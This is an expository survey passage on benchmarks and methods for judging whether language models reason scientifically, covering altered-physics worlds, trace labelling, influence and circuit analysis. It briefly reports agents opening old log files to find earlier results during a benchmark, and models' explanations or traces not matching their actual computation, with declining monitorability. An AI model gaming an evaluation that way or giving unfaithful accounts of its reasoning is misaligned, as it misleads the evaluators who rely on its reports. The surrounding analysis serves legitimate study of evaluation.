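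Zhang ran five trials per model in each world. A trial counted as a pass only if the model passed each of the first three stages. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, the model's rules also had to be well organised, without repetition and with links between related rules.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
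| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These pass rates understate how much physics the models got right. All three of GPT-5.5's failures in the F = mv world came from poor organisation, and without that requirement the total number of passes there would be 9 of 15. Gemini failed the first stage four times, and Zhang concludes that it had brought back F = ma. But in three of those trials, the predictions it made from its own rules were right for the altered world, so those rules can't simply have been F = ma. The first stage also failed any answer that contained a banned word such as "mass" or "friction", even in a denial, so vocabulary may explain some of the failures.

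One of Claude's failures in the Aristotelian world is also debatable. Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air, and Zhang marked this wrong because Aristotle's followers held that a vacuum is impossible. But none of Zhang's eight conditions for the rules mentions a vacuum, and Claude had passed both earlier stages in that trial. It may have had no way to infer the required answer.

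Decay World produced the result that Zhang considers most telling. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models typically made this error by assuming that energy decays and working back to the quantity in the question. For example, a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres should have a swing of 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. A model that makes the energy shrink by 1 percent per second instead gets about 6 centimetres, because the energy in a spring is proportional to the square of its swing.

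This is good evidence that models can wrongly use real-world relations in calculations about an altered world. It is weaker evidence that the models understood the direction of change, since everything in Decay World shrinks. The rule is also ambiguous. If a pendulum's swing loses 1 percent per second, the height it climbs to loses about 2 percent, because height is proportional to the square of a small swing. Both are measurable, but the rule can't hold for both, so a solver has to guess which one it covers.

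The slip doesn't always occur either, since none of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world gave a real-world ratio. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models. The results apply to models available by mid-2026.

### A pendulum that never swings

Zhang's questions about the F = mv world don't include a pendulum, but a pendulum question would separate the laws clearly. The units are consistent if the law is written as F = kmv, where k is a constant. A falling body has a weight of mg, so it falls at the constant speed u = g/k, whatever its mass. This matches Zhang's observation that a boulder and a pebble fall side by side at a constant speed.

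Now hang the weight on a light, rigid rod of length L and release it from rest at an angle θ₀ from the vertical. The rod pulls along its own length, so it doesn't affect motion along the arc. The part of the weight that acts along the arc is mg sin θ, directed towards the lowest point, and the speed along the arc is L dθ/dt. The law becomes

kmL dθ/dt = −mg sin θ

Dividing by kmL and replacing g/k with u gives

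dθ/dt = −(u/L) sin θ

For small angles, θ can replace sin θ, as it does for a real pendulum. The angle then shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, and the solution is

θ = θ₀ e^(−ut/L)

In a world where F = mv, a pendulum creeps towards its lowest point without ever passing it, because its speed depends only on the present force, which is zero there. With a rod one metre long and a falling speed of one metre per second, a pendulum released at 10° is at 3.7° after one second, 1.4° after two and 0.07° after five. A real pendulum is fastest at the lowest point and carries on up the other side.

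The usual pendulum formula and every published correction to it give the time for one swing. The pendulum here doesn't swing, so a model that recalls any of them gives the wrong kind of answer. But a real pendulum in very thick syrup creeps to rest in the same way, and a model could recall the textbook solution for that case, which is called heavy damping. Zhang's observations guard against this when the model has to find the law, because they include a block behaving the same way in empty space, where nothing can resist it.

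### Relevance, scale and resistance to memorisation

Most tests of discovery give the model numbers instead of descriptions. In *NewtonBench* (2025), Zheng, Tam and colleagues argue that the designers of such tests face a trade-off. They want laws that resemble real science, that are numerous, and that a model can't have memorised. Obscure real laws meet the first and third aims, but there are few of them.

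LLM-SRBench, which Shojaee and colleagues released in 2025, illustrates two other choices. One part contains 111 known laws in rearranged form. A designer could, for example, rearrange Newton's law of gravity to give distance instead of force:

r = √(Gm₁m₂/F)

This is easy to do on a large scale, but a model that recognises the variables can recall the original law and rearrange it. The other part has 128 synthetic laws, which are hard to solve by recall, but Zheng and colleagues consider such equations too remote from real phenomena. In both parts the model receives a fixed table of data, so it never has to decide what to measure.

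PhysGym, by Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), lets agents experiment on 97 physics problems and varies how much prior knowledge the evaluators supply. An agent asked to find the formula for a pendulum's period can recall it before taking a measurement if the inputs are called "length" and "gravity". If they are called x₁ and x₂, it has to rely much more on data. Names also carry legitimate clues, such as which quantities can be negative, so this method may not separate prior knowledge from the ability to discover as cleanly as Wiemann and colleagues believe.

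Zheng and colleagues try to meet all three aims by altering known laws. They start with 12 laws and change an operation or a number in each. For example, they might change the exponent of distance in the law of gravity from 2 to 1.5. They adjust the units of the constant to keep the equation consistent. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make a medium one, and a further round makes a hard one. This gives 108 laws, each used in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent measures the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to work backwards using other equations the researchers supply.

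GPT-5 did best of the 11 models in the 2025 study. It found the correct form of the law in 73 percent of tasks, whether or not the values of the constants were right. It scored 92 percent on easy laws measured directly, but 30 percent on hard laws in the most complex systems. Small amounts of measurement noise also sharply reduced accuracy.

An easy task can require little discovery. An agent that assumes the force depends on a power of distance can find the exponent from two measurements. If doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83, the exponent is 1.5. Wiemann and colleagues similarly criticize NewtonBench for changing the parameters of known laws but keeping their general form. This slightly overstates the problem, since some changes replace addition with multiplication.

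The differences between models still suggest that the test measures more than knowledge of physics. DeepSeek-V3 found 10 percent of the laws, and DeepSeek-R1 found 40 percent. DeepSeek built both on the same base model but trained R1 to reason at length before answering. Their training therefore covered much the same physics, and R1's advantage probably came from how it used the data in the test.

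### Twenty-two worlds with separate scores for prediction and explanation

DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark by Wiemann and colleagues, uses laws further from textbook equations. In one of its 22 worlds, a force fades exponentially with distance. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, everything drifts in a preferred direction, or a force regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. The researchers tell the agent that the laws may differ from real ones, but not how.

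In each round, the agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they move, what charge they carry and when to measure them. It can also propose a law and have software fit the constants. In the published examples, it gets at most 16 rounds. To pass, its law's prediction error must be below 10 percent of the natural variation in the particles' paths, and its explanation must score at least 9 out of 10.

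Each model made five attempts at every world. The table gives results from May 2026 for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts | Average explanation score (out of 1) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5% | 9% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 9% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
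| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Opus 4.7 passed half the worlds at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had a 26 percent chance of success in every world, it should have passed 78 percent of them, so its successes were concentrated in certain worlds. The strongest models did worst where they had to uncover something hidden, such as an extra dimension or several kinds of particle. Counting a world as passed after one success in five attempts is generous, because a scientist with five rival laws would still have to find out which was right.

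GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine the constants. The effect of extra rounds is better evidence for this than the average explanation scores, which differ by only 0.02, within the margin of error. With up to eight rounds, GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7, but after the fourth round its explanations and pass rate hardly improved, even as its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 kept improving on all three measures and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanation at 16 rounds.

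The researchers also tested whether the models chose useful experiments. They gave the models data from randomly placed particles and compared the results with those from experiments the models had designed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did better with their own experiments, while the open models did about equally well with either. A model that only matched data to stored laws would gain less from choosing its measurements, so this is some evidence that the two stronger models were testing ideas.

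A model can also miss the law because it chose a poor experiment. In the world where the force reverses, one run of Opus 4.7 tracked particles long enough to record their oscillation, and found the law. Another run with the same prompt recorded what looked like a steady force, switched to even shorter measurements, and never recorded the reversal. Its data covered only one regime, like the drag measurements taken only in slow flow.

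### Invented rules in chemistry, ecology and other sciences

Physics has unusually compact laws, so success there may not carry over to other sciences. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe five virtual worlds they built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The worlds are based on physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect, and each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. An agent called Albert, which can run on different language models, has up to 24 hours to look for the rules with simulated instruments.

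With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two chemistry rules but every causal one. It found no more than three rules in physics, ecology or genetics with either model. A single score for "scientific reasoning" would hide these differences.

The scoring favours the models in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha count only the best of three runs in each world, and they don't subtract marks for false rules. An agent that lists 20 guesses could therefore score the same as one that states only five rules, all of them correct. In early runs, some agents opened old log files to look for earlier results, so the team now isolates each run.

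*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from six disciplines. In the "Real" half, a model looks for a formula that fits published scientific data better than existing formulas do. In the "Parallel" half, the researchers add new terms to a published formula and hide the result in a simulator. For example, a formula for how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground might gain a term that weakens the shaking further with distance. The model then chooses which measurements to request, and the simulator returns results with realistic noise.

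GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 percent of the Parallel tasks. On a scale that gives partial credit, it scored 72 out of 100, compared with 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58 for GPT-5.5. The researchers used medium reasoning settings, so the models may be capable of higher scores.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much memory helped. They first gave the models only the names and descriptions of the variables, without data, and asked for the published formula. All 14 models recalled 11 of the formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. The models recovered the published part of the hidden law in 92 percent of cases when the formula was well known, and in 61 percent when no model had recalled it. But they recovered the complete law in only 12 to 13 percent of cases in both groups. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law of how materials absorb light, every model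 found the familiar part but none found all the added terms. A test that gives credit for partial recovery can therefore reward recall even when the complete law is new.

### Whether real physics gets in the way

A model that can reason from laws might still fail an altered-law test because it keeps falling back on the true law. Similarly, a British driver in France can drift to the left side of the road without having forgotten how to drive. If this interference explains the failures, the tests underestimate how well a model would reason about a real problem, where its knowledge of the true law would help.

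Testing this requires a true law and an altered law in otherwise identical tasks. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, provide such pairs. In an easier version of each task, the model receives a formula that combines both laws through a hidden switch, and has to work out which law is in force. In a harder version, it receives no formula. For 20 classic laws, the table gives the share of runs in which the model submitted exactly the right expression after seeing four measurements:

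| Model | True law, formula supplied | Altered law, formula supplied | True law, no formula | Altered law, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 88% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 92% | 48% | 53% | 0% |

When given a formula, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did about as well with altered laws as with true ones. This is strong evidence that their knowledge of real physics doesn't stop them from accepting a different law when the data support it. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did much worse with the altered laws, so interference from knowledge of real physics is a plausible explanation for some of their failures.

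Without a formula, none of the nine models in the study recovered any of the altered classic laws from four measurements. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge may have held the models back. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had too little information. Four measurements are enough to recognise a law one already knows, but many unfamiliar formulas will fit the same four points. An ordinary equation-fitting program would probably fail with the same data too.

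The scoring also misses partial success. The researchers drew a second set of laws from papers published between April and September 2026 and gave GPT-6 Astra eight measurements of each altered law. Its predictions were accurate in 65 percent of runs, even though it seldom found the exact expression. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models often fit a polynomial, a flexible sum of powers, instead of looking for a physical idea. Such a fit interpolates between the measurements and may fail outside their range.

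When GPT-6 Astra chose its own measurements, it solved only 31 percent of these tasks within eight steps, and runs that needed more steps counted as failures. With no fixed limit, it recovered the exact law in 17 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent when it had four preset measurements. The 31 percent result therefore does not necessarily conflict with DiscoverPhysics, in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained an advantage from choosing experiments.

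In SciLaws-Bench, models found the complete altered law about as often when they had memorized the original as when they hadn't. If familiar formulas interfered, models should have succeeded less often on the laws they had memorized. However, well-known formulas may also be simpler, which could cancel out some interference.

Agents can also fail at experiments when the physics is real. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in 105 simulated scenes that obey ordinary mechanics. The models had to apply forces, move objects and take measurements to answer questions such as which of several spheres is hollow. Their accuracy ranged from 25 to 67 percent. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to answering too early, exploring inefficiently and making poor use of the simulator's feedback, not to gaps in the models' understanding of physics. An agent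 with these habits would also fail in a world with altered laws, and an evaluator could mistake its poor experimental technique for an inability to set aside the real laws.

Evaluators can avoid this mistake by including a world with ordinary laws. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a simulated room with three movable balls and normal physics. Each of the other 14 basic scenes changes one law of that room. A model's score in the ordinary room shows how much of its failure elsewhere is due to the altered law.

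### Instructions, judges and human scores

An evaluator's instructions can themselves cause errors. Wiemann and colleagues warn every agent that the laws may be unfamiliar, yet one of their public worlds has an ordinary inverse-square force. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had more trouble explaining this world than other models did, possibly because the warning led them to look for something stranger. Without the warning, however, a model could reasonably assume real physics, and the evaluators would be penalising it for not expecting a trick.

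The graders can be wrong as well. Zhang used a Claude model and a GPT model as judges, and a human audit settled their disagreements. On the content of the Aristotelian answers, the audit agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes. In the F = mv world, it agreed with the Claude judge in 10 of 12, so neither judge was better in both worlds. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that weren't in the answer.

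DiscoverPhysics relies on a single judge, and at least one of its published verdicts looks doubtful. In one two-dimensional world, gravity is altered by replacing the usual operator with a fractional power of it. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the test particles almost perfectly, but the judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10. The judge wrote, incorrectly, that the ordinary operator would produce an inverse-square force in two dimensions. It produces a force proportional to 1/r, as in the benchmark's own gravity world. If the fractional power is one half, the altered force is exactly inverse-square, and the model's formula was right.

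Other teams have checked their judges more thoroughly. Zheng and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human experts 98.3 percent of the time on whether two equations were equivalent, a narrower question than whether an explanation is good. Huang and colleagues compared theirs with the majority view of five experts and found that it agreed with them about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

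It is also unclear how well people would do. Zhang tested no people, and Wiemann and colleagues compared only language models. A pass rate of 40 percent in the F = mv world might be poor for a physicist, or good given that answers have to avoid the word "mass". Beginners could even have an advantage, since many students believe that a steady push produces a steady speed until a teacher corrects them. A fair comparison would give people the same observations, computing tools and number of measurements, and score their answers by the same rules.

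### How new the invented laws are

Many laws in these tests already exist in physics. The exponentially fading force in DiscoverPhysics is the Yukawa force, which Yukawa proposed in 1935 to explain what holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have also written at length about dark matter, extra dimensions and the ether, each of which inspired one of the DiscoverPhysics worlds. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are curated rather than genuinely novel.

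A model could therefore pass by recalling a list of unusual forces, fitting each to the data and keeping the best. It would be retrieving patterns but not the answer, because nothing in the prompt reveals which force applies. The model also has to collect data that can distinguish the candidates. Physicists often work this way, as one would expect from Kuhn's account of solved problems. A pass is good evidence that a model can use experiments to choose among known ideas, but much weaker evidence that it could come up with an idea nobody has written down.

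Combining several unusual features in one world makes a list of complete laws less useful, just as combining changes does in the spring problem. But success would still show only that the model can recombine familiar parts, which Chang and colleagues' small networks also did.

Invented laws also become familiar once researchers publish them. A table in *EvoSCM* (2026) summarises what an agent is supposed to discover in each of the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics, and models trained on the table could recall the answers. Wiemann and colleagues keep the other 11 worlds private, and Rowstron and Chadha don't publish the details of any of theirs. For models trained after these papers came out, scores on the private worlds will be more reliable evidence of reasoning.

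## What reasoning traces and model internals can show

Two models can give the same answer to an altered-law question for different reasons, so evaluators also study how a model arrives at its answer. They can read the reasoning trace, which is the text and tool calls a model produces before answering. If they have access to the model itself, they can also link an answer to training documents or examine the calculations inside the network.

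### Labelling the steps of scientific agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a solid melts. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as working out which metals are dissolved in a liquid. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

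The findings about reasoning come from a sample of 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled them in two passes:

1. It marked each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, commitment or final answer. Every result that a tool returned counted as evidence.
2. It linked steps that bear on one another, for example where a result contradicts a hypothesis or one hypothesis replaces another. Each link needed a supporting quotation.

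Software then searched the linked steps for patterns. If no link led from a result to a later step, the agent had ignored that evidence. If contrary evidence led the agent to a new hypothesis, this counted as refutation-driven revision.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from signals given off by its hydrogen atoms. It proposed a structure and simulated its signals. One signal came from six hydrogens in the simulation but only three in the measurement. The model wrote that this ruled out the structure, then submitted it anyway on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

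Overall, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the traces and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26 percent. The results for the three models differ considerably:

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |

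These figures are consistent with the overall averages, but the text of the same appendix gives revision rates of only 4 percent for Claude and 1 percent for GPT-4o, so the comparison between models is uncertain.

The 68 percent is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, so longer runs are more likely to be counted. An agent that overlooks 5 percent of its results would do so at least once in 40 percent of runs with ten results, and in 79 percent of runs with 30. This may be why Claude, which did best on the tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, also had the highest rate of ignored evidence.

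The labelling rules probably raise the figure too. They count even a list of files as evidence and require the labelling model to omit uncertain links. The rate was highest, at 82 percent, in the procedural tasks, where many results need no interpretation. Human experts agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels in 25 traces, but people who check existing links can easily overlook a missing one.

The 26 percent isn't a success rate either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Comparing revisions with unresolved contradictions is more informative. Claude revised a hypothesis in 41 percent of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 percent, though one trace can count towards both. The study is good evidence that these agents sometimes disregarded results that should have led them to revise a hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that they usually did.

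### Whether better software around the model helps

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changing the scaffold can't repair these failures. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, neither of which made the agent keep a record of its beliefs.

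*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold that led an agent to tie every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. An agent that simply planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never explicitly updated a belief. *EvoSCM* reports that agents with an explicit, revisable model of causes and effects gave more accurate explanations and predictions than ordinary agents. The *EvoSCM* result is better evidence of improved reasoning, since an agent can fill in a record of its beliefs without relying on it.

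Newer models can also update beliefs correctly when the task calls for it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models violate the rules of probability when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models calculate the probabilities exactly. A model may still fail to update correctly during a long experiment.

### Changing the evidence behind an answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models by altering the data instead of labelling the trace. Their 18 main questions concern single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. A typical question is which gene marks a certain type of cell. Zhang and Li removed the relevant evidence from some versions of the data and changed it in others to point to a different answer.

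A run counts as evidence-grounded if it meets three conditions. The agent must answer correctly with the original data. When the evidence is missing, it must change its answer or say that the data can't support one. When the evidence is reversed, it must switch to the answer that the reversed evidence supports.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
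|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still answered PECAM1, as the only option left, and received full marks on the benchmark.

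Choosing PECAM1 was sensible, because the question required a choice and the agent knew the biology. Keeping a textbook answer when the data are reversed can also be sensible. If an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the textbook is wrong and a 1 in 50 chance that someone has mislabelled the data, contrary data are about 20 times as likely to come from a labelling error as from an error in the textbook. But most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so their traces don't show the agents weighing these possibilities.

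The researchers then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent. This is strong evidence that the agents could analyse the data and that their knowledge of the genes had often kept them from relying on it.

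Zhang and Li also prove that no single run can establish whether an answer depends on the evidence. Any trace could have come from an agent that would change its answer if the data changed, or from one that would not. Like Block's similar argument, this one concerns what is logically possible, and a trace can still make one of these more likely. For example, an agent that never opened the data file can't have taken its answer from it.

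What a reader learns from a trace also depends on what they look for. When Zhang and Li gave language models the traces and the original answer key, the models nearly always scored an agent that ignored reversed evidence above one that followed it. When asked to judge whether the answer followed from the data, the models ranked the agent that followed the evidence higher more than 70 percent of the time.

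### The short route through a resistor grid

Physicists can often avoid a long calculation by using a principle such as symmetry. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 380 problems with such shortcuts and measures the accuracy and length of each model's solutions.

In one problem, identical resistors connect neighbouring points in a square grid of 25 points. One corner is at zero volts, the opposite corner is at voltage V, and a third corner is at V/2. The solver has to say which of five statements about other points are true.

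Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the third corner swaps the zero corner with the V corner, so the voltages at any point and its mirror image must add up to V. A point on the diagonal is its own image, so its voltage is V/2. This confirms three of the statements. Without using this symmetry, the solver has to find 22 unknown voltages from 22 equations.

The shortcut is less complete than Xu and colleagues suggest. Symmetry alone doesn't rule out the other two statements, which put one point at V/4 and its mirror image at 3V/4, because those values add up to V. The true values are about 0.33V and 0.67V, but showing that the statements are false takes a further calculation. Using both of the grid's diagonal symmetries reduces that calculation to five unknowns. Even an expert's solution may therefore combine a principle with some algebra.

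The seven models date from 2025 or earlier. With no hints, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 35 percent of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 9 percent. Telling o4-mini-high which principle to use raised its score by only half a point. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may already be able to identify when a principle applies but misapply it.

A solution's length is a poor measure of whether a model used the principle. Models trained to reason at length used about 10,000 tokens per problem, versus about 1,000 for other models, but were more accurate on average. A long solution may use symmetry and then check the result by calculation, and a short one may be a guess. Xu and colleagues estimate that physicists need only about 100 tokens, but that excludes any reasoning they don't write down.

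### Why a written trace can mislead

A model can also do work that doesn't appear in its trace. In Science News, Kambhampati compares reading a trace to being a fitness trainer on the phone, who asks for ten crunches and hears the client make suitable noises and say they are done. A model may likewise have learned to write what people write when they reason. Kambhampati also points out that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach correct answers, and that a trace can be right when the answer is wrong.

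Evaluators can test whether a model uses its trace by editing the trace. Suppose a model solving the falling-block problem has written that the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre. The evaluator changes this to 100 and lets the model continue. If the model works from the text, it should now give a compression of 42.6 centimetres. If it still gives 27.6, it may have settled on the answer before writing the trace, or it may have noticed the edit and corrected it.

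In a related test, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier run. When agents inherited nearly all the steps of a failed run, their success rate on the hypothesis-driven chemistry tasks fell to 12 percent or less, so the earlier steps affected what the agents did next. Part of the effect may be physical, though, because in some tasks the inherited steps also used up a limited chemical sample.

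A model may be unable to describe its reasoning accurately even when it tries to. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that the process determining whether a model keeps a conclusion may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the model's self-assessment can't access. The model could then hold a well-founded belief while judging it unjustified.

Traces may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to how well a model has learned to predict text and to some changes in network design. A missing step in a newer model's trace is therefore weaker evidence that the model skipped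 it.

### Which training documents shaped an answer

Influence analysis looks for the training documents that made an answer more likely. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. This is far too expensive for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the change:

influence ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here gₐ is the direction in which moving the model's parameters makes the answer more likely, and g_d is the direction in which training on the document moves them. H corrects for differences in how much each parameter affects the model's predictions. A document has a large positive influence if the two directions match after this correction.

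Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often stated the answer when the question was factual, but usually did not when it was mathematical, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many questions of the same type.

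This is good evidence that the models weren't looking up individual answers. It doesn't show that they derived the method, since a model that had memorised the slope formula and put in new numbers would produce the same pattern. The researchers also searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, so they may have missed documents containing the answers.

Influence scores are estimates, so it is useful to check them by changing the training data and seeing whether the model improves as predicted. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou and colleagues (2025) found that difficult mathematics examples helped with both mathematics and programming. When they adjusted the mix of examples accordingly, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 10 to 20 percent. That is a gain of about three problems, which is only modest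 support for the method.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the parts of a network that carry out a calculation. They can run a model on "36 + 59", replace one part's activity with its activity during a different sum, and see whether the answer changes. This shows whether the model uses the information in that part, which a linear probe can't show. The inductive bias probe tests only how a model behaves after further training.

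In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) used circuit analysis on several open models. They found many units involved in addition, but no single procedure for it. Each unit responded to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. No one unit was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

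*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of components estimated the total, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation clearly doesn't match the computation. The components for final digits were also active in other settings, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so they weren't tied to the wording of an addition problem.

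In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that open models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining rotations. For example, on a dial with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A network may therefore be using one compact method even when its individual units seem to follow separate rules.

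### Whether many partial rules count as reasoning

A person who adds on paper combines memorised facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, with a memorised procedure for carrying. It would be inconsistent to call this reasoning but rule out a model's combination of partial rules just because its steps are different and no single one is the rule for addition.

It matters more whether the partial rules determine the answer. The sum of 36 and 59 must end in 5 and lie between 88 and 97, and only 95 does both, so the two rules together are as good as a proof. In the spring problem, a model might know that the compression increases with the height of the fall and decreases with the stiffness of the spring, but countless wrong formulas also satisfy these rules. A model with only these rules would have to interpolate from known cases to find the answer.

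A model that reasons from laws must also change its answer correctly when a law changes. An evaluator could ask for 36 + 57 in base 8, where "10" means eight. The correct answer is 115, but a model that can only use its decimal rules will say 93. Programmers often use base 8, so a model that says 115 might have a separate set of rules for it. A less common base would make a better test.

Knowing the circuit can help an evaluator choose such tests. A model that combines an estimate with a final digit should get the last digit right but miss the total by a multiple of ten when its estimate is too rough. Large numbers are a good place to look for these errors because the model has had less training in estimating them.

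## What new discoveries by AI show about reasoning

An evaluator who writes a test usually knows the answers, so the answers can leak. An open problem has no known answer to leak. This is the basis of the argument from novelty:

1. Before the model solved the problem, nobody had written down a solution.
2. A model can retrieve only what somebody has written.
3. The model therefore didn't retrieve its solution.
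4. A model that didn't retrieve its solution must have reasoned its way to it.

Even experts can mistake a known result for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

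A model can't retrieve a complete solution that doesn't exist yet, but it can retrieve a known method and apply it to a new problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing mathematical tools, though their use on this problem appeared to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician."

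A program can find a new result by search, generating thousands of candidate solutions and keeping whichever one passes a check. A new result alone therefore shows only that a model did more than recall an answer. To learn how much more, we need to know what was new, how many attempts the model made and what people contributed.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a group of on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. With n switches, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

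OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations within about a day of each other in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

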